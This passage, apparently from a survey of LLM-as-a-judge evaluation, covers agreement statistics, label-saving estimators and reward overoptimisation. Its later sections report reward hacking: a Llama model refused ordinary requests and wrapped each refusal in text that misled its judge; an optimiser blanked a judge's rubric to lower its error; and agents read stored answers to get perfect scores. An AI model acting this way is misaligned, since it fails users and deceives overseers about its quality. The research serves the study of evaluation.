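For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote their own answers, which other experts assessed blind. The authors solved 92.4% of these questions, and the experts preferred the authors' answers to every model's 74% of the time. But the authors had an advantage because they had written the checklists that their answers had to meet. They had also rewritten each question or checklist, in about 30 attempts on average, until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items, so the questions were selected to be hard for a model. The blind preferences are better evidence of the authors' lead over the models because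 they don't depend on the checklists, although the authors were still answering questions from their own careers.

The LLM judge put the six models in exactly the same order as the experts did. It also agreed with individual experts about the order of the answers to each question more than they agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders:

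| Kendall's τ | Two experts | LLM judge and one expert | Ceiling for a judge with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Order of rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Order of checklist scores | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two experts ordered 67% of pairs the same way. The LLM judge and an expert agreed on the order of about 74%.

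Arnal and colleagues call it "wrong-headed" to conclude that the judge represents the average expert better than another expert would. They say the judge scored the best models too high and the worst too low, and that its stronger correlation is an artefact of its more variable scores. The judge's rubric scores have almost the same average as the experts' scores, 3.65, but the differences between models are indeed about 1.7 times as large. On the checklist, however, the judge was harsher than the experts on all six models, and generally more so on the weaker ones.

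Stretching the scores can't explain the agreement. Multiplying every answer's distance from 3.65 by 1.7 doesn't change the order of the answers, so τ stays the same. Ties between scores can't explain it either, because the same pattern appears when the judge and the experts rank the answers directly.

Lower noise is a more plausible explanation, and it is also why a model of a judge can outperform the judge. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how well a judge with no noise would do if the experts differed only by chance. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.34 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(π × 0.34/2), or 0.51. A perfect predictor of what the experts share would correlate with one expert at √0.51, or 0.71, which corresponds to a τ of 0.51. The LLM judge's figures are slightly below these ceilings, as expected if it captures most of what the experts share.

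But agreement at this level doesn't require much reading. Imagine a judge that ranks the six models in the same overall order for every question, without looking at the answers. The experts' average ranks for the models, from best to worst, were 2.13, 2.85, 3.24, 3.73, 4.18 and 4.87. The fixed order's average rank correlation with an expert depends on the squared differences between its ranks and the expert's, which add up to about 16.8 per question on average:

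rank correlation = 1 − 6 × 16.8 / (6 × 35) = 0.52

That corresponds to a τ of roughly 0.4, which is also higher than the 0.34 between two experts. The LLM judge scored 0.47, so it seems to have detected something about individual answers, but much of its agreement could come from identifying which answers came from generally stronger models. This could also explain why it exaggerated the differences between models.

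A judge that relied on general quality would be useful for deciding which model to buy and less useful for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to act on. On the 100 questions that were most difficult for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, Fable 5 lost its lead and came second, but the judge would still rank it first.

The wider spread does matter when there is a pass mark. The LLM judge gave Mistral Large an average of 2.72, below the rubric's threshold of 3, whereas the experts gave it 3.04. So the two sets of scores would lead to different decisions about many answers, even if the answers were ranked in the same order.

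### Research ideas

An LLM judge can also get the order badly wrong. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIDEABENCH*, asked language models to propose research hypotheses of 80 to 150 words and had other models score them from 1 to 10. The total is a weighted average in which originality counts most:

score = (2 × originality + 1.5 × impact + feasibility + 0.5 × clarity + 0.5 × specificity) / 5.5

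To check an early version of this critic, the researchers rewrote the ideas behind highly cited landmark papers in the same format. The landmark ideas averaged 4.78, while the models' hypotheses averaged 5.20. Fifteen ideas from papers chosen for oral presentation at the ICLR conference averaged 5.54, only slightly higher than the models' hypotheses.

The main cause was hindsight. The critic had learned about the landmark ideas in training, so it rated them as familiar, at about 5 for originality. A model's fluent recombination of existing ideas matched nothing in its training and could get about 8. With equal marks for everything else, that difference changes the total score by 2 × 3/5.5, or 1.1 points. A hypothesis could also gain marks for clarity and specificity by naming many methods and restating known mechanisms precisely, even if its new contribution was vague.

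Mo and colleagues revised the critic over seven rounds. It now searches for earlier papers related to each hypothesis and must use the results to justify its originality score, without overriding them from memory. The search has a cut-off date, because otherwise the critic could find the landmark paper itself and count that against the idea. Under the new rubric, clarity and specificity scores depend on how precisely a hypothesis describes its new contribution. Theoretical ideas don't lose points for lacking laboratory work, and hypotheses that restate a known mechanism can only get a limited impact score.

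They then tested the new critic on seven ideas from award-winning machine-learning papers. These averaged 7.71, compared with 6.33 for the best model's hypotheses and 1.80 for deliberately weak ones. The researchers had rewritten the seven ideas to state what was new, which may have raised their scores under the new rubric. They also revised the rubric knowing which ideas should score highest. The result shows that the critic can recognise good ideas when their novelty is spelled out, but it is weaker evidence that the critic can find an important idea whose value nobody has noticed yet.

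The repair was less successful outside computer science and physics. Landmark papers scored 1.50 points higher than the strongest model's ideas in computer science, but only 0.28 points higher in biology. In crowded fields, the search tends to find earlier work on the same topic even when an idea is a real advance.

People agreed with the critic most often on the clear cases. A small group of language-technology researchers compared 100 pairs of computer-science hypotheses, and the critic chose the same winner as the majority 77% of the time. Agreement was 96% on the 27 pairs with a large margin and about 70% on the other 73. The volunteers were not specialists in every topic, and Mo and colleagues regard a study with domain experts as the most important check still missing.

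### Four kinds of difference

A model judge with *missing context* lacks information that a careful person would use. The early research critic lacked a list of earlier papers, and giving it one changed its scores. Legal models are harder to test this way if they lack human judges' unofficial knowledge, because most of it is unwritten.

Giving a model more information doesn't correct excessive *rule-following*. GPT-4o had the sympathetic facts about the defendant but disregarded them. Researchers can detect this by changing a fact that the rule treats as irrelevant and checking whether people's verdicts change while the model's stay the same. They still have to decide whose response is better. Language models' omission bias may also be a form of excessive rule-following, if it comes from applying a rule against causing harm more strictly than most people do.

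*Exaggerated spread* is the easiest difference to correct. In EuroExec, multiplying each model's distance from the average rubric score by 0.59 brings the LLM judge's scores close to the experts':

corrected score = 3.65 + 0.59 × (judge's score − 3.65)

With the correction, the largest error for any model falls from 0.40 points to about 0.1. This test favors the correction because it was fitted to the same six averages. The correction also wouldn't improve the judge's ranking of individual answers.

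Rescaling can't restore lost disagreement. When three LLM critics compared pairs of research hypotheses, they agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.97), while human volunteers agreed much less (κ = 0.44). Adding more critics like these would make the verdict look more certain without representing the people who disagreed with it. The Moral Machine network preserved disagreement because it predicted the share of people who would make each choice. For example, it predicted that 27% would let the car kill the person.

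## How many careful judgements are still needed

Rescaling the LLM judge's scores in EuroExec was simple because experts had already spent about 4,130 hours assessing the same answers. A judge saves little time if people have to do that much work for every new system. The usual shortcut is to compare the judge with experts on a small sample and, if they agree often enough, rely on the judge alone from then on. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) criticises this shortcut.

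A judge that approves everything could pass this check. If 90% of a system's answers are right, the judge agrees with careful people on 90% of them without reading any, but it scores the system at 100%, which is 10 points too high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a system's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. The errors for two systems could go in opposite directions, so the judge is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. The best models often differ by only a few points, and ranking those reliably would take an agreement rate above 99%.

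A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its own answers as the key. The systems it marks all get the same 80 right, plus some of the other 20. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key and costs the system a point:

| Correct answers out of 100 | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 85 | 95 |
| 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 80 |

Real systems don't improve on their judges this neatly. But when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ranking of the ten best models changed a lot, even though 79% of those answers were correct.

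High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge is informative, either. If 95% of a system's answers deserve approval, a judge that approves 95% of answers at random gets the average exactly right and agrees with careful people 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). But people would have to check as many answers to confirm that average as they would to estimate it without the judge.

A judge's bias can also change with its instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which the instructions included sample verdicts. When most of the samples were approvals, the judge's estimate of a system's accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 percentage points for the same answers, and its agreement with people did not improve. Samples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. A developer who edits the instructions therefore has to measure the bias again.

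### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Once developers have some gold labels, they can correct the judge's average with a method called *prediction-powered inference*. It is close to the two-phase sampling that the lecture site used:

1. The judge scores 10,000 of a system's answers and approves 82% of them.
2. People carefully check another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 74%.
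3. The judge scores the same 200 and approves 84%, so it is 10 points too generous.
4. Subtracting 10 points from 82% gives an estimate of 72%.

As a formula:

estimate = average judge score on the 10,000 + average of (gold label − judge score) on the 200

The estimate is lower than the 74% that people accepted because the judge approved slightly more of the 200 than of the 10,000. This suggests that the people happened to get a slightly better batch than usual. How far to trust that suggestion depends on how well the judge tells good answers from bad. Suppose the verdicts on the 200 were:

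| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 140 | 28 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 24 |

This judge makes quite a few mistakes, so the developer should probably act on only part of the 2-point difference. A weight λ controls how much:

estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 200)

With λ at 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge. If the 10,000 answers are numerous enough to treat their average as exact, the variance of the estimate is

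[Var(gold) − 2λ × Cov(gold, judge) + λ² × Var(judge)] / *n*

where *n* is the number of gold labels. This is smallest when λ = Cov(gold, judge)/Var(judge). Substituting that value gives

Var(gold) × (1 − ρ²) / *n*

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(gold)/*n*. Each gold label therefore counts for up to 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen gold labels, no unbiased method can do better.

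In the example, the best λ is about 0.58:

| | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (λ = 0) | 74% | 3.1 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 72% | 2.9 points |
| Best weight (λ = 0.58) | 72.8% | 2.7 points |

The judge agreed with people on 82% of the 200 answers, but ρ is only 0.49. The 200 gold labels therefore give about as much precision as 262 would without the judge. Having the judge score a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly change this, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the small number of gold labels.

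The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't reveal which of the answers that nobody checked are bad.

### At most twice the labels

The judge's correlation with gold labels can't be very high if it makes at least as many mistakes as the system it is judging. Suppose a system gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. Even if the judge catches all the bad answers, it also rejects 10 good ones, so half of its 20 rejections are mistakes. ρ² is then 0.44, and each gold label counts for 1.8 labels. If the system and the judge each made one mistake in 100, ρ² would be 0.49 and each gold label would count for 1.98.

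Dorner and colleagues prove that the figure never exceeds 2 when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the system's own score. With the judge's help, 200 gold labels are then at most as useful as 400 without it, no matter how many answers the judge scores. The result assumes yes-or-no gold labels on a random sample and an unbiased estimate. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system can save more labels. The limit is 4 if it makes half as many mistakes and 20 if it makes a tenth as many.

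The paper's tests used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, adding a model's judgements usually multiplied the effective number of gold labels by well under two. The factor clearly exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, although it slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave probabilities. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. A chatbot's score on that test is its win rate, so the theorem doesn't cover chatbots that win less often than the judge agrees with the experts, but the factor stayed below two for them as well.

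The theorem is discouraging only when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues regard tasks that are much easier to judge as the main exception. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is easier than drawing one up, so a judge could be far more reliable than the system that wrote the timetable. The theorem may also be less discouraging when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when they use a strong model to evaluate a cheap, weak one.

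Judging whether a lecture is misleading, or whether a philosophical critique succeeds, may not be much easier than writing a good one. Noise in the gold labels also limits how many of them a model can save on such questions. If two raters correlate at only 0.30, even a perfect predictor of their shared opinion correlates at 0.55 with either of them, so each rating counts for at most 1.4 ratings with the predictor's help.

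Newer judge models don't necessarily save more human judgements. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68% of chatbot comparisons. If both answers are equally likely to win and the judge errs equally often in each direction, that implies a correlation of 0.37 between its judgements and people's votes. Combining 200 human votes with the model's judgements would then give an estimate about as precise as 231 human votes alone. Much of the disagreement may come from noise in people's votes or differences in their tastes, which a better judge couldn't fix.

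### Reusing old gold labels

Prediction-powered inference can go wrong if a developer checks 200 answers once and uses them to correct the judge's scores for every later system, because the judge's average bias depends on how good the system is. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its *specificity*). If a system is right half the time, the judge approves 60% of its answers, which is 10 points too high. If a new system is right 80% of the time, the judge approves 78% of its answers. Subtracting the old bias of 10 points gives 68%, which is 12 points too low, while the uncorrected figure is only 2 points too low.

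Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that uses the two error rates separately:

corrected score = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the new system, the formula gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.80, the right answer. It works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These may change, because judges trained on older models' answers tend to do worse on newer ones, and many models favour their own answers.

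This flexibility can make the score less accurate. If the developer estimates the error rates from 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, the corrected score for a system that is right half the time has a typical error of 4.6 points. Labelling 200 of the system's own answers instead, and ignoring the judge, would reduce that to 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected judge to do better. Even at 90%, it does better only for systems whose true score is between 17% and 83%.

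None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini met it. Correcting GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on Chatbot Arena removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, but the 95% confidence intervals extended about 9 to 13 points on either side.

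Prediction-powered inference with the best weight can't do worse than people alone, because it also treats the checked answers as direct evidence about the system. The answers are direct evidence only when they come from that system. The developer has to estimate the best weight, which adds error when there are few labels.

### Planning the number of reviews

Kim turns the same mathematics into a way to plan a study. Suppose a hospital would need *n*\* expert reviews to estimate the quality of a chatbot's advice precisely enough without a judge. With a judge that scores *N* answers, it needs

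*n* = *N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)]

If *n*\* is 200 and the judge scores 2,000 answers, the number of reviews depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation with experts (ρ) | ρ² | Expert reviews needed | Minimum with unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
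| 0.95 | 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb, that the number of gold labels needed falls by about ρ² × 100%. A correlation of ρ = 0.55 therefore saves about 30% of the experts' work.

To use the table, the hospital needs to estimate the correlation ρ in a pilot study with experts. If the pilot overstates the correlation, the hospital will order too few reviews. The correlation may also vary between parts of the task. Kim cites research on empathic communication in which chance-adjusted agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

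It then makes sense to send experts more of the cases where the judge is weak. In one of Kim's examples, the judge's ρ² is 0.8 on half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 on the other half. The plan with the fewest reviews uses 33 on the first half and 61 on the second, for a total of 94. Reviewing the same share of each half would take about 101, only slightly more. Concentrating reviews where the judge is strong takes far more, since a plan with 150 reviews there still needs 45 where the judge is weak, for a total of 195.

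*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows how many human labels a judge can save when developers want to know which of two systems is better. The share saved is the squared correlation between the difference in people's scores for the two systems' answers to a question and the difference in the judge's scores for the same answers. A judge that gives both systems low marks on hard questions may correlate well with people overall, but this doesn't help to compare the systems. Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine-translation datasets. They point out that even a judge that tends to prefer the worse answer can save labels, because λ can be negative.

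### Which answers people should check

The judge's scores can also help a developer choose which answers people should read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a simple method. The developer sorts the answers into ten groups by the judge's score, has people check the same proportion of each group, and averages their verdicts, weighting each group by its size. A generous judge can't bias the result because its scores affect only which answers people read. In the paper's main tests, adding the best prediction-powered correction to this method reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

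More elaborate methods had mixed results. Checking more answers in groups where people's verdicts seemed likely to vary sometimes helped a lot, but it made the results worse when the model judge was confident about answers that people disagreed on. Using a first round of human labels to plan the second improved estimates for most of 19 question-answering systems, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. More accurate scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to identify the best one.

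The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies to unbiased estimates, so a developer can also save labels by accepting a little bias. If the developer knew a judge's error rates exactly, enough of the judge's verdicts would determine a system's score accurately without any further gold labels. In practice, the error rates are also estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the gold labels to restrict each error rate to a plausible range. This reduced squared error by up to 9%, or by about 30% when answers were grouped by the judge's confidence and each group had its own ranges. The gains were largest when there were few gold labels. If the true rate lies outside the range, however, collecting more of the judge's verdicts won't remove the resulting bias.

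Even finding out how reliable a judge is can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists. Its method draws 20 random batches of answers and measures the judge's correlation with other models on each. It then sends experts the batch whose correlation is closest to that of the whole dataset. The idea is that a batch that is typical in this respect will probably also be typical of how the judge compares with people. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy, and saved $1,041.67 on one medical dataset.

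### Replacing one of several annotators

All of these methods still involve some people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for when a model can take over. It requires at least three human annotators who have all labelled the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the others. For example, if the annotator set aside labels a comment "not toxic" and the other two label it "toxic", a model that labels it "toxic" is closer to them.

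The researcher repeats this for each annotator and applies a statistical test that allows for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt.

The judge that approves everything can pass this test too. Suppose that 90% of answers deserve approval and that each of three annotators is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The judge will agree with the other two annotators more than a given annotator does on about 7% of the answers, and less on another 7%. The judge and the annotator are therefore equally good by this measure, so with any allowance for cost the judge will pass if there are enough items. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for datasets in which one label is much more common than the others.

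The test also assumes that gold labels are unavailable and uses the other annotators' labels instead, so a model scores higher by repeating the annotators' shared mistakes than by correcting them. Passing shows that the model could join the panel without lowering the panel's usual level of agreement, which is useful only if the panel was good enough.

### When several answers are reasonable

Even careful people may think a question has more than one defensible answer. Suppose ten raters are asked whether a comment is toxic, and four say yes and six say no. Three of the six also think "yes" would have been reasonable, because the comment is toxic on one reading. Seven of the ten would therefore accept "toxic", but the recorded majority label is "not toxic". A moderator who wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should remove this comment, yet a developer who compares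 judges with the majority label will penalise a judge for calling it toxic.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual practice of asking raters for one answer with asking for every answer they consider reasonable, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using the fuller answers. In one toxicity task, the best judge by the fuller standard, Mistral Small, ranked second from last by the usual one.

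The existing datasets didn't record every answer that people considered reasonable, so Guerdan and colleagues had to test a range of assumptions about those answers. The 31% is the worst result across that range, not a typical loss. The problem is still real, because a split of four to six is compatible with many different views about which answers are acceptable, and collecting more single answers can't distinguish between those views.

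They recommend telling raters what to do when two answers seem reasonable, such as by adding a "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters can list every answer they would accept. For existing data, asking for both kinds of answer on 100 items was nearly as good as having the full information. These methods make the disagreement visible, but someone still has to decide what to do with a comment that is toxic on only one reading.

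### Gold labels that are themselves quick

Every correction in this section moves the judge's average towards the gold labels, even if those labels are wrong. If a developer uses 200 quick ratings to correct an LLM judge's scores for the polished but badly sourced lectures, the corrected average will be close to the quick viewers' 7, not the careful checkers' 4.

The votes on Chatbot Arena are gold labels of this kind, since visitors don't have to check the answers before choosing one. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any biased judge, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer can therefore treat quick ratings as another proxy and correct them too. If the gap between quick and careful scores varies by about 1 point from one polished lecture to another, the developer could measure the three-point overstatement to within about 0.2 points with 25 careful checks,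 which would take 125 hours at five hours per lecture.

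## What happens when systems are optimised to please the judge

Correcting a judge's average score helps little when developers use the judge to choose which answers people see or to train models to write new ones. Both uses favour answers that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's score for an output is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores correlate with true value at 0.71, and the judge picks the better of two random outputs 75% of the time. A developer now generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The judge's scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41 and the winning score averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,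 give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

The fraction here is 1/2, so the winner's true value averages about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the selection had been made directly on true value. The winner is still much better than a random output, which averages 0. But the judge overrates the winner by about 1.8 points, even though its errors average zero across all outputs.

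If this were the only problem, choosing the best of 10,000 outputs would raise the average true value to 2.7, and choosing from more outputs would never lower it. That guarantee depends on the errors being independent of true value and either normal or confined to a narrow range.

### Rare faults and misleading features

Suppose the judge's errors are normally distributed as before, except that one output in 1,000 triggers a fault and gets a score of 20 whatever its quality. Any output that triggers the fault will win, and its true value will be 0 on average. Statisticians say that errors like these have *heavy tails*, because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

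| Outputs to choose from | True value, selecting directly | True value, judge with normal errors | True value, judge with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When the judge has the fault, choosing from more outputs helps at first but eventually removes the whole benefit of using a judge. A careful check of 200 random outputs would miss the fault 82% of the time.

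Errors can also depend on the feature that optimisation changes. Suppose a summary of *L* hundred words has a true value of 4*L* − *L*²/2, so readers benefit from more detail up to 400 words. A judge learns from summaries of 100 to 300 words and fits a straight line, 1.7 + 2*L*:

| Length in words | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 300 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
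| 400 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 600 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| 800 | 17.7 | 0.0 |

The judge's scores correlate at 0.99 with the true value of summaries whose lengths appear in its training data. A model trained to raise those scores will still write longer and longer summaries, and each addition past 400 words makes them worse.

### Goodhart's law

These are examples of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the management of money in 1975. The usual wording, which came later, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), which has four variants:

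- *Regressional*: selection favours lucky errors as well as real quality, as in the best-of-100 example.
- *Extremal*: optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the proxy no longer tracks true value, as with the long summaries.
- *Causal*: the proxy and true value are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
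- *Adversarial*: the system under evaluation manipulates the proxy.

A developer who knows the size of the errors can correct for the regressional variant by shrinking the winning score, in this case by half. This removes the bias from the estimate without changing which output wins. The other variants are more dangerous because they can make further optimisation harmful.

### Measuring the rise and fall

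Measuring this effect with human judges would have meant paying for a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, either by choosing the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

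They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model. It is zero if the model's behaviour hasn't changed and grows as its outputs become less typical of the starting model. For best-of-*n* selection it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted two curves:

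best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly optimisation eventually pulls it down. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a gain of 1 when *d* is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero when *d* is 4, although that would take about 24 million answers.

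Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't suffer worse overoptimisation, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

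They attributed the eventual fall mainly to the extremal variant. They did not expect to see the adversarial variant because they thought their models weren't capable enough to produce it, and they warned that the curves might break down once models became capable enough.

Developers can also train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation still occurs with this kind of training, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits it too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

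The 2022 experiments also left it unclear how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as a version of the best-of-100 problem, in which someone has to choose among normally distributed outputs using only comparisons between pairs. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

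where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If *p* is 1%, 600 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 limit it to about 4.2. Having 500 times as many comparisons less than doubles the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 can't raise the limit any further and may lead to overoptimisation.

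Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the best gain closely followed √(ln *M*) (R² = 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to ln *M* fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to *M* fitted much worse (R² = 0.571). The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

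Neither study shows how people would have rated the outputs, since each used a reward model as its standard. Gao and colleagues point out that label error can also cause overoptimisation, an effect their experiments couldn't capture.

### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on requests with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores and used these judges to train three language models by reinforcement learning. The gold judge then scored the trained models' answers.

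The judges that answered immediately led to severe overoptimisation. The language models came to score close to 9 with most of these judges, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Some reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
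| The same, with a rubric for each request | 0.90 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.86 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High |

Agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance), predicted training results poorly. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to overoptimisation, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement appeared to succeed.

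Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. When they read its outputs, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and surrounding each refusal with text that misled the judge about what the rules allowed and how good the response was. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge gave high scores to these responses, though they were useless to the person asking. Its scores rose fastest only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, presumably once the model had learned this strategy.

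The judge already had instructions to give very low scores to text written to manipulate it. Liu and colleagues added more specific warnings, but these didn't work either. The same Llama model also beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. A similar model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, came close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

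This looks like the adversarial variant that Gao and colleagues had not expected from their models. It doesn't show that the Llama model was trying to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning can find such outputs by trial and error. The result depended on the starting model, as the other two models did much worse on the benchmark. But it undermines the common practice of using a stronger judge to check a weaker one, whereas a person would have found the problem in a few minutes of reading. Training the small judge on the gold judge's reasoning probably passed on some of the gold judge's weaknesses, so outputs that fooled one also fooled the other.

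### Optimising the judge itself

Developers also use automatic optimisation to improve a judge's instructions, which can go wrong in a simpler way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. A second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. At one point, the second model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything.

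The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the new instructions. A constant score of 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's original mixture of 4s and 5s. The reference scores were also less reliable than they might appear, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 code collections and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest.

In another case, agents got a perfect score by reading stored answers, although they could solve only 68% of the tasks themselves. Wahi's report covers one developer's systems, with at most 100 cases in each test, so it can't show how common such failures are. But neither failure required a mistake in the judge's reasoning. The optimiser counted any way of raising the score as an improvement, including exploiting the software that collected the scores.

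### Raters who approved more wrong answers

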